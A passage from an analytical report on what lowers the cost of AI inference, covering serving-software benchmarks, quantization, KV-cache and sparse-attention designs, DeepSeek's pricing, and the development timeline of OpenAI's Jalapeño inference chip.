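| AMD chips | DeepSeek R1, 4-bit, SGLang | Under 2 months | Almost 2× at the same speed per user | Patel and colleagues |
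| Nvidia B200 | DeepSeek R1, SGLang | About 4 months | 2× at some speeds | Patel and colleagues |
| Nvidia GB200 rack | DeepSeek R1, TensorRT-LLM | Just over 1 month | 1.2× at the maximum | Patel and colleagues |
| Nvidia H200 | DeepSeek R1, TensorRT-LLM, one server | 4 months | None | Patel and colleagues |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | DeepSeek-R1, MLPerf server | 6 months | 2.77× | Nvidia (vendor) |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | DeepSeek-R1, MLPerf offline | 6 months | 1.68× | Nvidia (vendor) |
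| Nvidia GB300 rack | Llama 3.1 405B, MLPerf server | 6 months | 1.52× | Nvidia (vendor) |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | Llama 3.1 405B, MLPerf offline | 6 months | 1.21× | Nvidia (vendor) |
| Nvidia GB200 | Low-latency work, TensorRT-LLM | 4 months | Up to 5× | Nvidia (vendor) |
| Nvidia B200 | gpt-oss-120b at 100 tokens/s per user | 2 months | Up to 5× | Nvidia (vendor) |

The gains are largest where the chip or the model was new. The H200 had been on the market longest, and Patel and colleagues say its software was excellent from the start and already close to the theoretical peak. They don't show how they calculated that peak. Nvidia's engineers may also have put more effort into newer chips. Chips of the H200's generation were still getting faster during those months with a different model and vLLM instead of TensorRT-LLM, so the H200's flat result describes one well-tuned setup and not all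 software for these chips.

In the MLPerf tests, some of the waste came from meeting time limits. The offline test lets a system process its requests in any order, while the server test requires a minimum speed and a short wait for the first token. In v5.1, the rack produced only half as many tokens on the server test as it did offline. By v6.0, it produced 82% as many. The 2.77-fold gain is a factor of 1.68 from generally faster processing multiplied by a factor of 1.65 from losing less throughput to the time limits. Nvidia credits fewer, faster kernels and a more even distribution of attention work among the chips.

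Some of the fivefold gain on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, came from better settings and an extra trained model rather than better code. Throughput rose from about 6,000 to 30,000 tokens per second per chip between August and October 2025, but the later measurement used larger batches than the public benchmark tested at the time. Nvidia also reports that adding a newly released draft model raised throughput from 10,000 to 30,000.

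### TileRT and the price of speed

TileRT is a persistent kernel for users who want the fastest answers. Engineers compile one model's whole decode process into a single program before it runs. Inside each GPU, some groups of threads fetch the next weights while others multiply or exchange results with other chips. In GLM-5.1's attention layers, one of the eight GPUs only selects the relevant earlier tokens, and the other seven do the rest.

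Shan and colleagues measured 494 tokens per second for one user with GLM-5 at 8-bit precision on eight B200s, with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The best conventional software in their data reached 136 tokens per second at the same precision and 256 at 4 bits.

TileRT's 494 tokens equal a third of the bandwidth ceiling of about 1,500, but it probably made only about a tenth as many passes as the ceiling allows. The ceiling assumes one token per pass, and TileRT probably used MTP. Shan and colleagues don't specify this, but vLLM's launch instructions for TileRT turn MTP on, and its speed tests assume an average of 3.2 accepted tokens per pass. At that rate, 494 tokens take about 154 passes.

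That figure understates how much bandwidth TileRT uses, because a pass that checks four tokens has to read more experts. If each token's experts are chosen independently, the pass reads about 109 gigabytes instead of 42, and 154 such passes use 26% of the chips' bandwidth. Neighboring tokens may share some experts, so the actual figure is probably between 10% and 26%. Even this specialized software leaves most of the bandwidth unused when it serves a single user.

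With 8,000 tokens of input, the speed drops to 340 tokens per second. Longer input adds cache reads, but for GLM-5 these add less than 1% to the weight reads. Other delays, or fewer accepted guesses, probably explain most of the drop. The type of text can greatly affect how well guessing works. TileRT's release notes report that another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, reached up to 590 tokens per second with MTP on synthetic tests but about 440 on real tasks.

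TileRT gives up a lot of total throughput. With 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, it processes 160 tokens per second per chip, counting input and output together. Ordinary software on B200s, also at 8 bits and with MTP, processes 1,249 when each user gets 55 tokens per second, so TileRT's tokens cost nearly eight times as much. At 4 bits, the highest figure SemiAnalysis measured on B200s is 4,134, or 26 times TileRT's rate. When Shan and colleagues tested it, TileRT could serve only one request per server at a time.

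TileRT can still save money for customers who need this speed, because the alternative may be buying special chips. Xiaomi and Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5, use TileRT to run fast services on ordinary GPUs, which they can switch to other work when demand falls. Xiaomi's version exceeds 1,000 tokens per second on a model with a trillion weights, according to TileRT's project page, but reaching that speed required changing the model as well as the software.

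Each new model needs considerable engineering work, because a change in its attention or expert selection invalidates much of the compiled program. GLM-5.1 was already a generation old when Shan and colleagues published their results. AI coding agents help with routine tuning, but new designs still need human experts.

### How far large fleets are from the roofline

Operators of large fleets seldom publish how much of their chips' capacity they use, so the evidence on what they could still save is indirect. They have already adopted the main techniques and can't get the same savings again. Patel and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind all separate prefill from decode and spread experts over many chips. PyTorch, the organization behind a widely used AI software library, reports that Meta also separates the two phases for large-scale traffic.

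The best public benchmark results give a rough idea of how much more serving software could save. In the offline MLPerf test, the GB300 rack produced 9,821 tokens per second per chip. For each token, DeepSeek-R1 does about 74 billion operations with its weights and, with 4,000 tokens of context, roughly another 72 billion on the KV cache. The total is about 1,400 trillion operations per second per chip, a little under a third of what a Blackwell chip can do at 8 bits. Reading the caches takes less than a fifth of the memory bandwidth, and reading the weights adds little when batches are large. On this estimate, the roofline allows about three times the throughput of one of the best-tuned systems with public results. The factor would be larger if more of the arithmetic ran at 4 bits.

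No software will achieve all of that. If half the roofline is a realistic limit, as Nvidia's detailed chip simulation suggests, the GB300 rack could produce about 1.6 times as many tokens as it did in that test. Software may already have delivered some of this gain. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that software improved performance by up to another 1.6 times between v6.0 and the September 2026 round, but it doesn't name the model or chip.

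Most fleets probably have more room to improve than that. Even experts get quite different results from the same chips. In v6.0, Nvidia itself entered four GB300 racks in the server test and got about 5,400 tokens per second per chip, a third less than Nebius's 8,064. Connecting four racks may have slowed them somewhat, but in the next round a system of the same size lost only 1% to scaling, so most of the gap probably came from tuning. Commercial fleets also handle uneven demand, many models and requests of every length, which benchmarks largely leave out.

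These figures suggest that better serving software could still cut the cost by a factor of perhaps two or three for a leading laboratory serving an established model at ordinary speeds. Larger gains are likely in the first months after a new chip or model design arrives, and for operators who haven't yet adopted the main techniques.

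## What changing the model can save, and the training it needs

Serving software has to work with whatever model the developer supplies. Changing the model can lower the minimum cost of inference on the same hardware by reducing the bytes or operations needed for each token, or the tokens needed for each task. These savings are software-limited, and preparing them can take anything from an afternoon to a full training run.

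### Storing numbers in fewer bits

Developers usually train a model with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and quantization stores those numbers in fewer bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the common formats divide the weights into small groups and add a scale for each group. One such format allows the sizes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, positive or negative. If the largest weight in a group is 0.09, the scale is 0.09 divided by 6, or 0.015. Another weight in the group, 0.032, is 2.13 times the scale. It is stored as 2, the nearest allowed size, which the chip multiplies by the scale to get 0.030.

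The table shows the effect on GLM-5, again with eight B200 chips and contexts of 100,000 tokens. It gives the bytes the server reads per token when requests fill most of its 1,440 gigabytes of memory.

| Weights | KV cache | Size of weights (GB) | Requests that fit | Weights read per token (GB) | Cache read per token (GB) | Total per token (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 8-bit | 1,488 | None | – | – | – |
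| 8-bit | 8-bit | 750 | 120 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 7.2 |
| 4-bit | 8-bit | 390 | 180 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 4-bit | 4-bit | 390 | 320 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights cuts the total by more than half, because the weights are half as large and the freed memory lets more requests share each read of them. The gain is smaller for a single user. In SemiAnalysis's speed tests, conventional software ran GLM-5 about 1.9 times as fast with 4-bit weights as with 8-bit ones.

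The quickest way to quantize a model is to round its weights after training, using some sample text to help choose the scales. This usually takes hours. If the rounded model makes too many mistakes, the developer can use quantization-aware training, which rounds the numbers during training so that the model adjusts to the errors. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, did this for the KV cache of its V4.1-Flash model during the last stage of training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the loss of quality from a 4-bit cache as marginal. DeepSeek kept the cache for the most recent 128 tokens at 8 bits because rounding did more harm there.

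Quantization can't go much further. Even one bit per weight would be only a fourfold saving over 4 bits, and the scales take up space too. With a one-byte scale for every 16 numbers, a 4-bit format uses 4.5 bits per number and a 2-bit format uses 2.5, so going from 4-bit to 2-bit saves a factor of 1.8 and leaves only four possible values per number. Some developers have already taken most of the saving. Willison (2026), *DeepSeek V4*, lists the larger model of DeepSeek's previous generation, V4-Pro, as having 1.6 trillion weights in 865 gigabytes, an average of 4.3 bits per weight.

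### Smaller KV caches

Redesigning the cache can save much more than rounding the numbers in it. An attention layer, the part of a model that retrieves information from earlier text, has many "heads" that each retrieve different information. In the original design, every head stores its own key and value for every token. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, instead stores one shorter list of numbers for each token, which all the heads share. GLM-5's compressed entries of 576 numbers are lists of this kind.

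DeepSeek's engineers distinguish three ways to shrink a cache, and their savings multiply: make each entry smaller, let one entry cover several tokens, or let several layers share an entry. V4.1-Flash does all three. Its published dimensions are enough to work out the size of its cache:

- An entry has 512 numbers, which take 288 bytes at 4 bits with their scales. An index key of 128 numbers adds 68 bytes, for a total of 356.
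- The model has 38 layers that can look back over the whole text. Only four of them make entries, and the other 34 reuse those.
- Three of the four layers merge every two tokens into one entry. Each token therefore adds 2.5 entries, or 890 bytes.

The cache for a context of 100,000 tokens takes up 89 megabytes in V4.1-Flash, compared with 5.5 gigabytes in GLM-5. If all 38 layers of V4.1-Flash kept a separate 16-bit entry for every token, its cache would take 48,640 bytes per token, 55 times as much as it does now. DeepSeek's first model needed about 389,000 bytes per token.

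It is hard to tell how much this reduces quality. V4.1-Flash outperforms its predecessor, V4-Flash, on nearly all the tests DeepSeek reports for the finished models, but it also has almost twice as many weights and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. DeepSeek found no systematic loss in its own tests, but warns that the model may sometimes select the wrong entries in untested situations.

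This design also needs much more preparation than quantization. Layers must be trained to use entries that another layer made, and DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with it from scratch.

### Fewer operations per token

A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic because each token uses only a few of its experts. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, or 3%. It is less than 33 times cheaper than an equally good dense model, because that model would need fewer than 1.6 trillion weights.

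A fairer comparison is the price of reaching the same test score. Gundlach and colleagues made this comparison for open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, as of November 2025. Mixture-of-experts models were the cheapest way to get high scores. Dense models were cheaper at the lowest scores but didn't get below an error rate of about 40%. However, the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had better training data, so their design may explain only part of their advantage.

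A developer can also train a smaller model. V4.1-Flash has a third as many weights as V4-Pro and uses a third as many for each token it writes. That is 16 billion weights for each token it writes, and it uses 8 billion for each token it reads. Before the final stages of training, it scored 74.1% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, compared with 73.5% for V4-Pro, and 79.4% on the programming test HumanEval, compared with 76.8%. But on SimpleQA Verified, which asks for isolated facts, it scored 42.3%, compared with 55.2% for V4-Pro. Smaller models can store fewer facts, though this matters less if they can look them up.

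V4.1-Flash uses fewer weights to read its input because most input tokens pass through only the lower 20 of its 40 layers. In an ordinary model, each layer makes its cache entries from the output of the layer below, so every input token must pass through all the layers. In V4.1-Flash, the upper 20 layers make their long-range entries from the output of layer 20, so only the last 128 input tokens pass through them. This nearly halves the arithmetic of prefill.

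Distillation helps a smaller model, called the student, keep more of the ability of a larger one, called the teacher. The teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, and the student learns to match these probabilities. This teaches the student more per token than ordinary text, which shows only the one token that the writer chose. In a newer version, the student generates the answers and the teacher scores every token, so the training corrects the student's own mistakes.

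DeepSeek uses distillation mainly to combine specialists. For its earlier V3.2 model, it trained separate versions for fields such as mathematics and programming, then used their answers to train a single model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that this training left the single model only slightly behind the specialists, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, closed the gap. V4.1-Flash had more than 40 teachers, some with different designs from its own, so an expensive model can teach a cheap one with a different design.

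Distillation takes little computing if a suitable student already exists. Training on a token takes about six operations for each weight the student uses, and the teacher's prediction takes about two for each weight the teacher uses. V4-Flash uses 13 billion weights per token. Training it on a trillion tokens with V4-Pro as the teacher would take about 2% of the arithmetic of V4-Pro's own main training run. But someone has to train the teacher first, and usually the student too. V4-Flash's own full training run took about a quarter as much arithmetic as V4-Pro's.

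### Sparse attention and DeepSeek's prices

In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear attention avoids this growth by using a fixed-size summary like Kimi K3's, but the summary can't preserve every detail. Sparse attention keeps an entry for every token and reads only the entries that seem relevant.

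DeepSeek added sparse attention to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, and released the result as V3.2-Exp in September 2025. In this method, which GLM-5 later adopted, a small component called the indexer scores every earlier token, and the main attention uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. With 128,000 earlier tokens, it skips more than 98% of them.

DeepSeek converted the model in two stages. It first froze everything except the indexer, which it trained on 2.1 billion tokens to predict which tokens full attention would weight most heavily. It then turned on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. This is less than 3% as many tokens as DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro from scratch.

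An even lighter conversion may be possible. *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) added a similar indexer to four Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, and left all the original weights unchanged.

DeepSeek measured the cost of both models on its own service, at a rent of $2 per chip-hour. At 128,000 tokens, V3.2-Exp cost about 3.5 times less for prefill and 6 to 7 times less for decode, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent*. The saving is much smaller than the reduction in tokens read, because the indexer still scores every token and the rest of the model works as before. Sparse attention saves little on short texts.

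The two models scored about the same on most tests. V3.2-Exp scored 19.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, compared with 21.7% for the older model. It also scored lower on the mathematics competition HMMT (83.6% compared with 86.1%) but higher on another competition, AIME (89.3% compared with 88.4%). DeepSeek attributes the lower scores to shorter answers and found that the gaps disappeared when both models wrote about the same amount. In an independent test on long texts, V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than the older model.

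DeepSeek cut its prices on the same day. The price of a million input tokens fell from $0.56 to $0.28, or from $0.07 to $0.028 for cached tokens, and the price of a million output tokens fell from $1.68 to $0.42. The cost of a request with 100,000 uncached input tokens and 1,000 output tokens fell from 5.8 cents to 2.8 cents. The new output price also applied to short requests, though sparse attention saves little on those. DeepSeek may have averaged the saving over all its customers, or accepted a lower margin on short requests.

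Researchers next tried to make the indexer more efficient. In GLM-5, once a text exceeds about 9,000 tokens, the indexer reads more from the cache than the attention whose work it is meant to reduce. At 100,000 tokens, it accounts for over 90% of cache reads. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) notes that the indexer's arithmetic also still grows with the square of the text's length. *IndexCache* (2026) lets several layers share one selection.

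V4.1-Flash goes further by having one layer in its upper half score the whole text during decode and pick up to 16,384 candidates. The later layers search only those candidates. Partly because of this, the arithmetic for each new token grows by only a quarter when the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

DeepSeek had already made large savings in the previous generation, V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations per token and 10% of its cache, although V4-Pro uses more weights.

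DeepSeek's later prices reflected more than its costs. It cut V4's price by 75% in May 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). In August it raised the peak-hour price of a million V4-Flash output tokens from $0.28 to $1.32 (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). DeepSeek said it charged more at peak hours to allocate its resources better (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek不再白菜价*), which suggests a shortage of chips at busy times.

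In September, DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash and announced lower prices, which it credited to the new design (DeepSeek, 2026). The table compares peak prices per million tokens. The V4-Flash prices come from *DeepSeek宣布API涨价* (张) and are converted from yuan at about 6.8 to the dollar. The V4.1-Flash prices come from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026).

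| Kind of token | V4-Flash, August 2026 | V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | Change in price | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input already in the cache | $0.015 | $0.006 | −59% | Cache a quarter of the size |
| New input | $0.44 | $0.30 | −32% | 8 billion weights used instead of 13 billion |
| Output | $1.32 | $1.20 | −9% | 16 billion weights used instead of 13 billion |

The price fell most where the design saves the most. But output tokens at peak hours cost over four times what they did before August, though the newer model is probably cheaper to run for long texts.

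### Fewer tokens for the same answer

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a developer can train it to write fewer. DeepSeek does this during reinforcement learning by subtracting a penalty for length from the reward:

reward = score for the answer − k × (reasoning tokens ÷ a reference length)

The penalty has an upper limit, and k depends on an "effort" number from 1 to 100 in the model's instructions, with higher effort giving a smaller k. If another 1,000 tokens of reasoning would raise the average score by 0.05, training pushes the model to stop earlier when the penalty for those tokens is 0.10 and to continue when it is 0.01. After training, changing the effort only requires changing the number in the instructions.

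V4.1-Flash writes about 60% fewer tokens at an effort setting of 25 than at 100, but its average score on eight hard reasoning tests drops from 76.3% to 67.1%, which means 39% more errors. Its score on the programming test DeepSWE drops from 74.2% to 66.0%. Settings in between offer a better trade-off. DeepSeek reports that efforts of 60 to 80 keep most of the accuracy of the maximum with less than half the tokens.

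Shorter reasoning also makes each remaining token cheaper to generate, because it keeps the KV cache small. Ma and Patterson point out that long chains of thought strain memory.

The limit on shortening reasoning is less clear than the limit on quantization. In the earlier FrontierMath comparison, GPT-5.2 needed about a ninth of o4-mini's tokens for a similar score, which suggests that better training can remove a lot of reasoning without lowering the score. But a model does a limited amount of computing per token, so a problem with many dependent steps requires either a long answer or a larger model. An agent also has to read its files and test results, however briefly it reasons about them.

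### Spending training compute to save inference compute

A conversion like V3.2's takes far less computation than a full training run. The table estimates the arithmetic at six operations per training token for each weight the model uses. It assumes a chip does 400 trillion useful operations per second, about 40% of an H800's peak rate with 16-bit numbers.

| Training run | Tokens (trillions) | Weights used per token (billions) | Operations (10²³) | Chip-days |
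|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2: adding sparse attention | 0.94 | 37 | 2 | 6,000 |
| V4-Flash, from scratch | 32 | 13 | 25 | 72,000 |
| V4.1-Flash, from scratch | 45 | 16 | 43 | 125,000 |
| V4-Pro, from scratch | 33 | 49 | 97 | 280,000 |

On 2,000 chips, the conversion would take about three days, and training V4-Pro would take about 140. These figures leave out failed runs, reinforcement learning and attention, which adds noticeably to the compute needed for V3.2's long training texts. For V3.2, DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on the later stages of training as on the main run.

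Even without a new design, developers can make inference cheaper by training a smaller model on more data until it performs as well as a larger one, though this takes more training compute. Normally they increase model size and training data together, which makes inference more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues use a relation from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) in which a model's size is roughly proportional to its inference compute and to the square root of its training compute. A hundred times as much training compute therefore produces a model that needs about ten times as much compute per token.

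A simplified calculation shows how quickly this exchange becomes expensive. Suppose a model's avoidable error has two equal parts, one from its limited size and one from its limited data. Each part is inversely proportional to the 0.3 power of the model's size or the amount of data, which is close to what researchers have measured. If the developer makes the model smaller, keeping the total error the same requires enough extra data to reduce the second part by as much as the first grew.

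| Size of the model | Training data needed | Training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 1/4 | 11 times | 2.8 times |
| 1/5 | 25 times | 5 times |
| 1/8 | 810 times | 100 times |

Halving the model's size takes little extra training compute, if enough data exists. At about a tenth of the original size, the error from size alone reaches the total error allowed, so no amount of data is enough. Developers probably already train most commercial models for longer than this balance between size and data suggests, because they expect to serve a great many tokens, so they have already made the size reductions that need the least extra training.

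Better methods can make a model cheaper to run without extra training. By the estimate above, V4.1-Flash took less than half as much arithmetic to train as V4-Pro, and it is also cheaper to run. DeepSeek credits better training data as well as the new design.

A new training run still uses scarce chips before it frees any. Suppose a laboratory serves its customers with 100,000 chips and takes 20,000 of them for three months to train a model that needs fewer chips per request. During those months it can serve a fifth fewer requests. If the new model needs half as many chips per request, it frees 50,000 chips, and the laboratory recovers the 60,000 chip-months of training in about five weeks. If the new model needs only 10% fewer, recovery takes six months, and by then a newer model may have replaced it. Researchers also need chips for experiments, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence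 Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that this separate need could also hold back progress.

### Savings that depend on the chip

Storing numbers in fewer bits saves memory and bandwidth on any chip, because software can expand them to a larger format just before multiplying them. DeepSeek expands V4.1-Flash's 4-bit cache this way so that the model can run on many kinds of hardware.

An operator with H200s can store a model in 4 bits but needs newer chips to get faster arithmetic. Nvidia's B200 can multiply 4-bit numbers directly, at about twice its 8-bit rate, but the H200 can't. The newer chips don't speed up every combination of precisions, though. V4 multiplies 4-bit expert weights by 8-bit intermediate results, which current hardware does no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek's engineers calculate that future chips could do it a third more efficiently. That part of the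 saving is hardware-limited, although V4 already exists and would benefit from it.

Large mixture-of-experts models also need fast links between chips. Ma and Patterson note that this design helps training but makes inference harder, because it needs more memory and communication. DeepSeek calculates that an expert in V4-Pro does 6,144 operations for each byte that the chips exchange to use it. A chip doing 4,500 trillion operations per second, roughly a Blackwell chip's 8-bit rate, therefore needs about 730 gigabytes per second of link bandwidth to run at full speed. The links inside a GB200 rack carry about 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. A typical network connection between separate servers carries 50 to 100, so if all the traffic has to use it, the chip can run at no more than about a seventh of its full speed.

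Decode usually runs well below a chip's full arithmetic rate and can work with slower links. But an operator with older eight-chip servers may save much less from a very large mixture-of-experts model than an operator with racks, and new software can't add the links the older servers lack.

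## How long a better chip takes to design and what AI can shorten

AI systems could in principle do almost all the work of designing a chip, but nobody can fully test the chip until a factory has made samples, which takes months. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a useful example because OpenAI and outside analysts have published dates for most of its development.

### From specification to volume production

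OpenAI developed its inference chip Jalapeño with Broadcom, which helps other companies turn chip designs into products. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of the work to mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team.

Architects first decide what the chip should do and how to divide its area among arithmetic units, memory and connections. They simulate many arrangements before choosing one. OpenAI had an architecture concept in late 2024, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

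Engineers then write the chip's logic as code, which specifies how data moves through the circuits at each tick of the clock. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) estimates that only 20% to 30% of the code in most large chips is new. The rest comes from licensed blocks and older designs.

Verification means checking that this code does what it should. Engineers feed the simulated chip millions of random inputs, compare the results with a reference model, and check some of the smaller blocks with mathematical proofs. They get through most test cases quickly, but the last 10% can take weeks of writing special tests. Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, surveyed 604 engineers and managers for its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) and found that verification took roughly half of project time and that most projects were behind schedule.

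Once the logic passes its tests, the team freezes it. Software converts the code into logic gates, and engineers use other programs to place the gates, wire them together and check that every signal arrives on time. Meanwhile, programmers write the chip's basic software on emulators, which imitate the unfinished chip at a much lower speed.

At tape-out, the finished layout goes to the factory. Jalapeño reached this point in November 2025, about 16 months after the work began. Wafers then usually spend three to four months in the factory. When the samples come back, engineers look for faults and get real models running on them. Accounts differ on when this testing began for Jalapeño. OpenAI's timeline shows its Codex model running on the chip in early 2026, while Shan and colleagues count only three months of work with actual chips by late August. OpenAI (2026) reports that by June, samples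 were running a model at the speed and power it planned for production.

The first version of a chip rarely goes on sale. A revision has to go through the factory again and needs a new set of masks, the patterns that print the circuits, which costs tens of millions of dollars. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. The revised version of OpenAI's chip, which should do about 25% more work per watt, was in the factory in August 2026.

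Qualification tests whether the chip is reliable enough for commercial use. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that this work was still under way in August, with the first deployments planned by the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to grow gradually during 2027, with most of the chips arriving late that year.

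The stages in the table overlap, so their lengths don't add up to the total.

| Stage | Dates for Jalapeño | Approximate length | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, specification and architecture | Mid-2024 to early 2025 | 7 months | Thinking and simulation |
| Logic, verification and layout | Early 2025 to November 2025 | 9 months | Thinking and simulation |
| Making the first samples | From November 2025 | 3–4 months for the wafers, then packaging | The factory |
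| Testing and programming the samples | First half of 2026 onward | At least 3 months by August | Physical samples and programming |
| Making the revised version | In the factory in August 2026 | 3–4 months for the wafers | The factory |
| Qualification and first systems | August 2026 to about January 2027 | 5 months | Physical samples |
| Growth to full production | 2027 | 12 months | The factories |

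The time from tape-out to shipping varies a lot between chips. Nvidia completed the tape-out of its Rubin chip in October 2025 and was starting to ship systems ten months later, in August 2026. Intel's Ice Lake server chip took far longer. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*, Intel first switched it on in December 2018, launched it in April 2021 and reached large volumes only in the second half of that year. SemiAnalysis considered verification and testing methods Intel's biggest problem.

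### If AI cut design work tenfold

Jalapeño took 16 months to reach tape-out. The first deployments are planned for December 2026, 13 months after tape-out, and most of the output comes about 24 months after tape-out. The table shows how the totals would change if AI shortened only the time before tape-out.

| Assumption | Months to tape-out | Months to first systems | Months to most of the output |
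|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's actual schedule | 16 | 29 | 40 |
| AI does half the design work ten times as fast | 8.8 | 21.8 | 32.8 |
| AI does all the design work ten times as fast | 1.6 | 14.6 | 25.6 |
| Design takes no time | 0 | 13 | 24 |

Cutting the whole design period tenfold would halve the time to the first systems, but the time to volume production, which matters more for the average cost of a token, would fall by only 36%. If only half the design work were cut tenfold, the time to volume production would fall by 18%. A figure between the two is plausible, because part of the design period goes to running simulations and layout programs. A full round of tests on a complex chip can take thousands of processor-core hours. Faster thinking can't speed up these runs, though extra computers can where tests can run in parallel.

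AI could also save time after tape-out. Tracing faults and writing software for a new chip are partly labor, and better verification might make a second version unnecessary, saving at least three to four months in the factory. But if a hurried design contained a fault that the tests missed, one extra version would take up about a quarter of the 14 months that the tenfold cut had saved.

Faster design wouldn't make new chips appear ten times as often. Chip companies overlap their projects, which is how Nvidia can release a chip every year although each one takes much longer than a year. OpenAI was well into developing Jalapeño's successor before it deployed Jalapeño. If design took less time, engineers could start later, when they would know more about the models the chip will serve. AI could also improve designs already in progress. OpenAI was making major changes to Jalapeño until the day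 it froze the logic.

Cheaper design may matter as much as faster design. *Why Classical Architecture Loops Strain* (2026), a book chapter from Harvard, cites estimates of about $540 million for designing a chip at the 5-nanometer generation, which is $54,000 per chip if 10,000 are made. A tenfold cut would reduce that to $5,400 per chip, and companies could then afford chips for narrower uses. The masks would still cost tens of millions of dollars, so they could become one of the largest expenses in such small production runs.

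### What AI has done in chip design so far

OpenAI reports that its models helped Jalapeño go from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for a high-performance chip of this kind. According to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, designing such a chip from scratch typically takes one and a half to two years. The nine months start with the first logic code, so they exclude hiring and most of the architecture work. Jalapeño took 16 months with that work included, so if the typical figure also includes it, OpenAI was two to eight months faster than usual.

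AI was not the only reason for the speed. Tom's Hardware notes that Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI is speeding up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. We can't tell from the dates alone how much each of these contributed.

OpenAI says that AI assistance made the chip's matrix-multiplication unit 10% smaller and another arithmetic unit 8% smaller. These savings are useful but modest: if the matrix units filled half the chip, for example, making them 10% smaller would free 5% of its area. OpenAI has built these circuits in working silicon, which is stronger evidence than a simulation, though by August it still had only engineering samples.

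Google has used AI on production chips for longer. In 2021 its researchers described in *Nature* a system, later named AlphaChip, that learns by trial and error where to place a chip's large memory blocks. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as human ones or better, and Google says it has used the method in several generations of its TPU chips. A group at the University of California, San Diego, built its own version and found that older automatic methods often did better. Google's researchers replied that the group had used much less computing power and had not first trained the system on other chips, which the method requires. Even if AlphaChip does beat other software, placing memory blocks is only one part of physical design, so on its own it can't shorten the whole cycle by much.

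Two of AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, later founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate chip design from beginning to end. That is a much bigger goal than placing memory blocks, and we can't tell from AlphaChip's results whether it is achievable.

Verification takes more time than any other part of design, so AI would have to speed it up to shorten the cycle much. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using AI for verification beyond trial projects, mostly to find the causes of faults, write tests and measure what the tests cover. Only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated into their verification work. The same survey shows late projects and a falling success rate for first silicon, so AI has not yet produced a visible gain across the industry. It may still have helped, because chips became more complex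 over the same period.

*Why Classical Architecture Loops Strain* suggests that progress in chip design may be slow because AI can propose many designs with far less effort than engineers need to reliably reject the bad ones. Mistakes that get through can be expensive. In 1994, five wrong entries in a table inside Intel's Pentium processor cost the company about $475 million.

The clearest gains from AI are in programming a chip that already exists. OpenAI's engineers used Codex to get three open-weight models running at high performance on Jalapeño within two months, although they hadn't planned to support any of them. For some parts of OpenAI's own open-weight model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. A new chip needs a lot of such code before it can serve customers, so AI can shorten the time between a chip's arrival and its first use by customers.

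### How much a new generation saves

Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, the successors to its Blackwell generation, give an idea of how much a new chip can save. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) analyzes results from the cloud company CoreWeave, which tested an engineering sample of the 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack on DeepSeek R1 with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball did not verify the measurements themselves.

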